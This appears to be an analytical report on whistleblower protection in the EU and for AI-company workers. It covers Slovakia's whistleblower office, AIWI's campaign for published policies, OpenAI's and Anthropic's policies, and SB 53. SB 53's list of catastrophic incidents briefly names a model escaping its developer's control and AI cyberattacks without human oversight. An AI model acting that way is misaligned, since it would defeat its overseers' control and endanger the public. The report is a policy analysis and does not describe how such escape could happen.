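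VoiceGuard also reported surprisingly good results for Luxembourg, where 80% of respondents felt that the organisation had handled their report professionally and 60% felt protected from retaliation. The comparable figure for the other five countries was 12.5%. If these percentages refer to the 16 whistleblowers, they must be based on five people in Luxembourg and eight elsewhere, so 80% would be four people, 60% three, and 12.5% one.

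Luxembourg scored only 13 in *Raising the Floor*, with zeros for all four of the standards that matter most in court. The other countries seem to have been Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Greece, Romania and Spain, all of which scored higher. Good practice in Luxembourg may make up for a weak law, but five people are far too few to establish this. Nowers suggests that the contrast reflects local cultural resistance elsewhere rather than a flaw in the Directive, but these numbers fall well short of supporting that conclusion.

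### Slovakia's attempt to abolish its whistleblower office

Slovakia scored 16.5 in *Raising the Floor*, joint fifth in the EU. But on 9 December 2025, three weeks before the study's cut-off date, its parliament passed a law to abolish the national Whistleblower Protection Office. A new body under direct government control would have replaced it, according to International IDEA's *Constitutional Court provisionally suspends abolition of Whistleblower Protection Office* (2025). President Peter Pellegrini vetoed the law, but parliament overrode him. The Constitutional Court then suspended it on 17 December, two weeks before it was due to take effect.

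The Commission began infringement proceedings, its procedure against countries that break EU law, on 30 January 2026, according to *EC Launches Infringement against Slovakia over Whistleblower Protection* (2026), by the Slovak news agency TASR. In February it also delayed a payment of €590 million from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which had originally financed the office. The government promised on 4 March to repeal the law. Parliament repealed it, and the Commission closed the case on 8 July, according to TASR's *EC: Infringement Closed after Repeal of Changes to Whistleblower Protection* (2026).

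WIN claims some of the credit for the government's retreat. *Government Retreat Marks Important Victory for Whistleblower Protections in Slovakia* (2026), by WIN and the European Whistleblowing Institute, says that the two organisations "drove a European effort" to support their Slovak partners and pressed the Commission to intervene. They may well have helped to persuade the Commission. But the Constitutional Court had already stopped the law on a motion from the Slovak opposition, there were protests across the country, and the €590 million was itself a strong reason to retreat. Outside pressure probably mattered, but we cannot tell how much of it was due to WIN.

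The office is still under pressure. In early 2024 the government tried to weaken whistleblower protection with a bill that targeted police officers' protection. In October 2026 the office criticised the interior minister for comments about withdrawing protection from a group of officers, according to Rádio RSI English's *Interior Minister Criticized Over Call to Withdraw Police Officers Whistleblower Status*.

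### Should the EU reopen the Directive?

Article 27 required the Commission to report on the Directive's impact by 17 December 2025. The evaluation was still under way on 27 November 2026, when experts from all 27 EU countries met in Brussels to discuss preliminary findings from the study supporting it. Slovenia's anti-corruption commission (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije) described the meeting in *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*. The evaluation could lead the Commission to propose changes to the Directive, and both employers and campaigners have reasons to want some.

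The main issue for employers is cost. A company with 50 workers must run a reporting channel even if nobody uses it for years. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body that includes employers and trade unions, found in 2026 that small businesses often lack the resources and expertise to do this well. It recommended exploring channels that several companies or a whole sector could share.

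Employers could also argue that reporting channels are hard to justify the expense of when few people use them, since Transparency International found that authorities and organisations process few formally recognised reports. Transparency International attributes the low numbers to workers who don't know their rights, can't get advice or fall outside narrow legal definitions. Both explanations could be partly right, and the number of reports alone isn't enough to tell. The Directive already allows companies with 50 to 249 workers to share resources for receiving and investigating reports, so the EU could ease much of the burden on small firms without changing the law.

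Campaigners would like the Directive to cover more subjects. Many of those the EESC consulted also considered its scope too narrow, particularly on social and workplace issues. But the Commission is trying to reduce the burden of regulation on business, and Nowers reports concern that reopening the text might do more harm than good. Once the Commission proposes an amendment, governments and members of the European Parliament can try to weaken other parts of the law.

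The Government Accountability Project concentrates on better national laws, official guidance on what the Directive means, and infringement cases against countries that do not comply. This seems the better course for now, because most of the weaknesses it found are in national laws, and the Commission has made little use of its power to challenge them. But guidance cannot extend the Directive to new subjects such as workplace safety, so some workers would have to keep waiting for protection.

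Pressure from the Commission can lead countries to change their laws. Bulgaria, Greece, Ireland, Latvia and Romania have amended their original laws, and Nowers attributes several of the changes to Commission feedback or to conditions on recovery money. But the recovery fund must make its last payments by the end of 2026, which leaves the Commission more dependent on infringement cases.

Civil society groups can ask the Commission to open such cases, but they cannot make it act. In September 2023, the German group Whistleblower-Netzwerk complained that Germany's law broke the Directive on 12 points, according to heise online's *Late whistleblower protection*. These included limits on the choice between reporting internally and externally, and the lack of compensation for non-financial harm. More than two years later, Germany still had the lowest score in the EU. On 3 December 2026, the European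 Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into how the Commission handles infringement complaints in general (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens own-initiative inquiry into Commission’s handling of infringement complaints*, 2026).

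## What has WIN done for people in technology and AI companies?

WIN's own work for technology workers is modest. It has collected whistleblowers' stories for an online handbook and helped write a guide for technology workers in the UK. Its work for people at AI companies has mostly been to support the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit. Two former technology entrepreneurs, Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, founded AIWI in 2024 under the name OAISIS.

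### Stories from whistleblowers

The Tech Worker Handbook is an online guide for people in the technology industry who are thinking about blowing the whistle. Ifeoma Ozoma led its development, according to The Signals Network's *Big Tech Accountability Depends on Better Protection for Whistleblowers* (2024). She had broken a non-disclosure agreement to accuse Pinterest of racism, sexism and pay discrimination.

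WIN runs the Whistleblowers' Corner of the Tech Worker Handbook, where people who have gone public, or are willing to, describe what happened in their own words. According to the handbook's *Stories*, journalists leave out much of the experience, and WIN hopes that fuller accounts will encourage others to speak up. These accounts can prepare a reader for what might happen, but they come from an unusual group, since The Signals Network estimates that for every technology whistleblower who goes public, dozens stay anonymous.

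AIWI's case studies, which WIN publicised in March 2026, partly fill this gap. They cover 16 anonymous cases and six named ones. One of the named whistleblowers, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI without signing an agreement not to criticise the company. According to AIWI, he risked losing about $2 million in equity, which was 85% of his family's net worth at the time.

The Whistleblowing International Network's *AIWI Publishes AI & Tech Whistleblower Case Studies* (2026) credits another insider's testimony with shaping the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. The insider is presumably Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal research in late 2021. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, so she may have influenced the final text but did not prompt the law.

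### Where can an AI worker get help?

WIN's member organisations do more for individual technology workers than WIN itself. Psst, which joined as an Associate in May 2025, runs an encrypted store called the Psst Safe, where insiders can record a concern without revealing their identity. Psst checks each deposit and looks for others that match. If two or more people have recorded the same problem, Psst offers them legal advice on disclosing it together, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *WIN Welcomes New Associate* (2025). A group is harder to discredit than one person, but if only four people at a company know about a problem, a joint disclosure may not hide who made it. Depositors who don't want to wait for a match, which may never come, can ask for legal and media help immediately.

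The Signals Network, also an Associate, supports people who have taken information to the press. Between July 2022 and September 2023, 37 technology whistleblowers asked it for help. Whistleblower-Netzwerk in Germany is a full Member and hosts AIWI, which is a partner of WIN.

Most organisations that support whistleblowers have no AI experts, as AIWI's *Contact Hub* acknowledges. AIWI therefore offers them technical advice and runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. AIWI warns people not to tell it the details of their concern, because those conversations are not legally privileged and could come out in court, but Psst's lawyers can offer privileged advice.

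### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

On 30 July 2025, AIWI called on AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, the internal rules on who may report what and how the company will respond. AIWI's *AI Companies* lists over 30 organisations and experts as supporters, including WIN, the Government Accountability Project, Psst, The Signals Network and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In WIN's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), director Anna Myers urged technology companies to adopt clear, effective policies and "let the public know about them".

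The campaign sets two levels of openness. At the first, which AIWI treats as the minimum, a company publishes its full policy, including whom it protects, how it investigates and which outside authorities workers can approach. At the second, it also publishes results, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation and the share of whistleblowers who later left the company.

AIWI argues that many dangers from AI will be visible only to insiders, and that outsiders can't judge whether a reporting channel is safe without seeing its rules. Publishing whistleblowing policies also helps staff, since asking about a policy may suggest that you plan to use it. One insider told AIWI that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Based on interviews and an anonymous survey, AIWI also says that many AI workers don't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system,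 though people who answer such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

Companies seem to risk little by publishing their reporting procedures. The procedures contain no trade secrets, and firms such as the chip equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken already publish theirs. But one unnamed company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

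### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

When the campaign began, OpenAI was the only leading AI company that had published its whistleblowing policy. It released a three-page version in October 2024, after criticism of the agreements it used to stop former staff from disparaging it. Anthropic published a partial policy in December 2025, and OpenAI replaced its own with a 13-page version in January 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

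It is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising its policy when it received AIWI's feedback. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first AI company to publish without pressure from a scandal or regulators. But SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to have an anonymous reporting channel, took effect about two weeks later.

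Anthropic's whistleblowing policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Reports go to the executive responsible for the scaling policy, or to the company's president if they concern that executive, and neither is independent of management. Anthropic promises to monitor how well the whistleblowing policy works, including through external reviews, and AIWI considers it the first leading AI company to promise this publicly.

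OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers far more, but it treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. A report of misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of safety rules, can lead to an investigation. OpenAI aims to acknowledge such reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. A concern that a model is dangerous gets a review, which the policy distinguishes from a formal investigation. The review is meant to check that the right people are making the decision and have enough information.

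AIWI counts the new deadlines among the policy's main improvements, but OpenAI lists them only for reports of misconduct. Someone who warns about a dangerous model hears back only when the review is over. A disagreement about risk may involve no wrongdoing to investigate, so there is a reasonable case for handling safety concerns differently. But the public most needs this channel to work for safety concerns, and OpenAI makes weaker commitments on them.

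The policy bans retaliation and lets staff report to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first. But its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A company that wants to remove a whistleblower will often cite poor performance, so the policy's protection depends largely on who decides whether the feedback is honest.

A published policy is also not a legal right. US employment contracts commonly let a company dismiss staff at any time, and AIWI warns that such terms may override promises in a policy. It therefore advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before making a serious internal report. It also cites research in which people who reported internally made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure does not show that internal reports are riskier, because if 90% of whistleblowers report internally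 first, they would make up about 90% of retaliation cases even if every route were equally risky.

The legal reason for caution is stronger, because the US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Nobody knows how often AI companies retaliate against whistleblowers, partly because none of them publishes the results that AIWI's second level requires. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that 57–67% of the whistleblowers it studied had suffered retaliation. But its 30 cases came from lists of well-known whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Famous cases may well involve more retaliation than ordinary ones, so the figure is a poor estimate of an AI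 worker's risk.

### Which laws protect AI workers?

From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The European Commission opened a reporting channel at its AI Office in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of AI providers can use it anonymously, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). For about eight months, then, people could report breaches of the Act without being sure of legal protection, unless their report also concerned a subject the Directive already covered, such as product safety.

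Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at leading AI developers. They can report a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a "catastrophic risk". They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone within the company who has authority over them or can investigate. Large developers must also give people who use their anonymous channel monthly updates on the investigation, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*.

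There is no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The Senate and House versions were both still pending when Smulison wrote *The Future of AI Regulation*, an undated article for the National Whistleblower Center. The bill would protect employees, former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law, security failures that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger. Workers could not sign these rights away in an employment contract.

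AI companies have resisted some of these efforts. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. That argument is stronger for disclosures to the press than for confidential reports to a regulator.

### A danger that breaks no law

Suppose a safety tester at a large AI company finds that its new model gives confident but wrong advice about drug doses in several languages. She expects a few users to die each month if the company releases it. Her managers disagree and plan to go ahead, and no law prohibits the release. She warns a public authority, and the company dismisses her.

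If she works in the EU, her first problem is that the Directive protects reports of breaches, and a danger alone is not a breach. The AI Act may help, because it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include harm to public health. If she reasonably believed that her company had failed to do this, the Directive would protect her. But if the company had studied and documented the problem and decided that the risk was acceptable, she would be disagreeing with its judgment, and a court might not treat that as reporting a breach.

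Going to a journalist would not solve this, because the Directive's exception for imminent dangers covers only dangers that come from a breach. Her earlier warnings to her managers may not be protected either, because giving them was part of her job, and few EU countries clearly protect warnings of that kind. She would be better off in Ireland, where national law also covers actions that endanger health or safety, as OpenAI's policy for its Irish staff states.

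In California, SB 53 covers her because testing for dangers is her job, though it would not cover a contractor or someone at an outside testing organisation who made the same discovery. But her warning does not meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. That requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the deaths she fears would happen one at a time. The incident must also take one of a few listed forms, which include expert help with a biological weapon, an AI system carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control, but not wrong medical advice.

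California's general whistleblower law protects reports of illegal conduct, so it doesn't help her if the release is legal. The SEC's whistleblower protections might help if her company had told investors that the model was safe in those languages, but her complaint would then be about misleading investors, and she would have to make it to the SEC itself. If she had found that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, SB 53 would probably have protected her.

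| Rules | What a worker can report | Is the tester covered? | People other than employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Directive and Article 87 | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU law | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach | Contractors and many others |
| SB 53 | Breaches of SB 53; dangers from catastrophic risks | No | Not covered |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Federal breaches, security failures, substantial and specific dangers | Probably | Independent contractors |
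| AIWI's proposals | Breaches of state or federal law; dangers to health, safety or national security | Yes | Contractors, outside evaluators and many others |

### AIWI's proposals for better laws

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), AIWI's guide to drafting such laws, proposes covering dangers to public health, safety or national security however they arise, which would protect the tester. Ganz and Koch cite New York's general whistleblower law, which already covers dangers to public health and safety. They would also accept a weaker version that keeps SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion but drops its list of qualifying incidents. That version would still leave the tester unprotected if each death counted as a separate incident.

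Protecting the tester would not require the company to take her advice, and it could still release the model as long as it did not punish her for the warning. An employer could object that AI safety staff disagree about risk all the time, and that a broad rule would turn every lost argument into a legal claim. Ganz and Koch would ask whether someone with similar expertise could reasonably have believed the same thing, which should exclude careless claims. They also want regulators to have technical AI experts available, because the authority receiving the report has to understand it.

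They would explicitly protect reports that workers make as part of their jobs ("duty speech"), because an employer could otherwise argue that a tester who reports a danger is only doing her job. An employer would struggle to argue this under SB 53, which protects only people whose job involves such risks. But SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people a worker may report to.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). One of them, Mikita Balesni, believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. Another, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, although talking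 to METR was his job. Neither WIN nor any of its member organisations seems to have commented publicly.

Ganz and Koch would place a heavier initial burden of proof on the worker than the Directive does. She would have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal, not just that the dismissal followed it. The employer would then need "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Ganz and Koch would also presume retaliation if the employer acted against her within 90 days of the report. This would help a worker dismissed quickly, but an employer could avoid the presumption by waiting longer.

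Ganz and Koch propose that compensation for whistleblowers at AI companies explicitly include equity, since compensation limited to lost salary could leave them much poorer. Equity makes up roughly half of many engineers' pay at Anthropic, according to self-reported data that Ganz and Koch cite. They also propose letting foreign workers who report wrongdoing stay in the US temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe their report, since losing a job can mean losing a visa.

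Their guide is more cautious than the 20 standards about public disclosure. Ganz and Koch recommend leaving protection for it out of US laws because they consider such protection unprecedented there. That overstates the obstacle, since US law already protects many public disclosures by federal employees. Leaving it out may make a bill easier to pass, but workers would then have no protected way to warn the public if the authorities ignored them.
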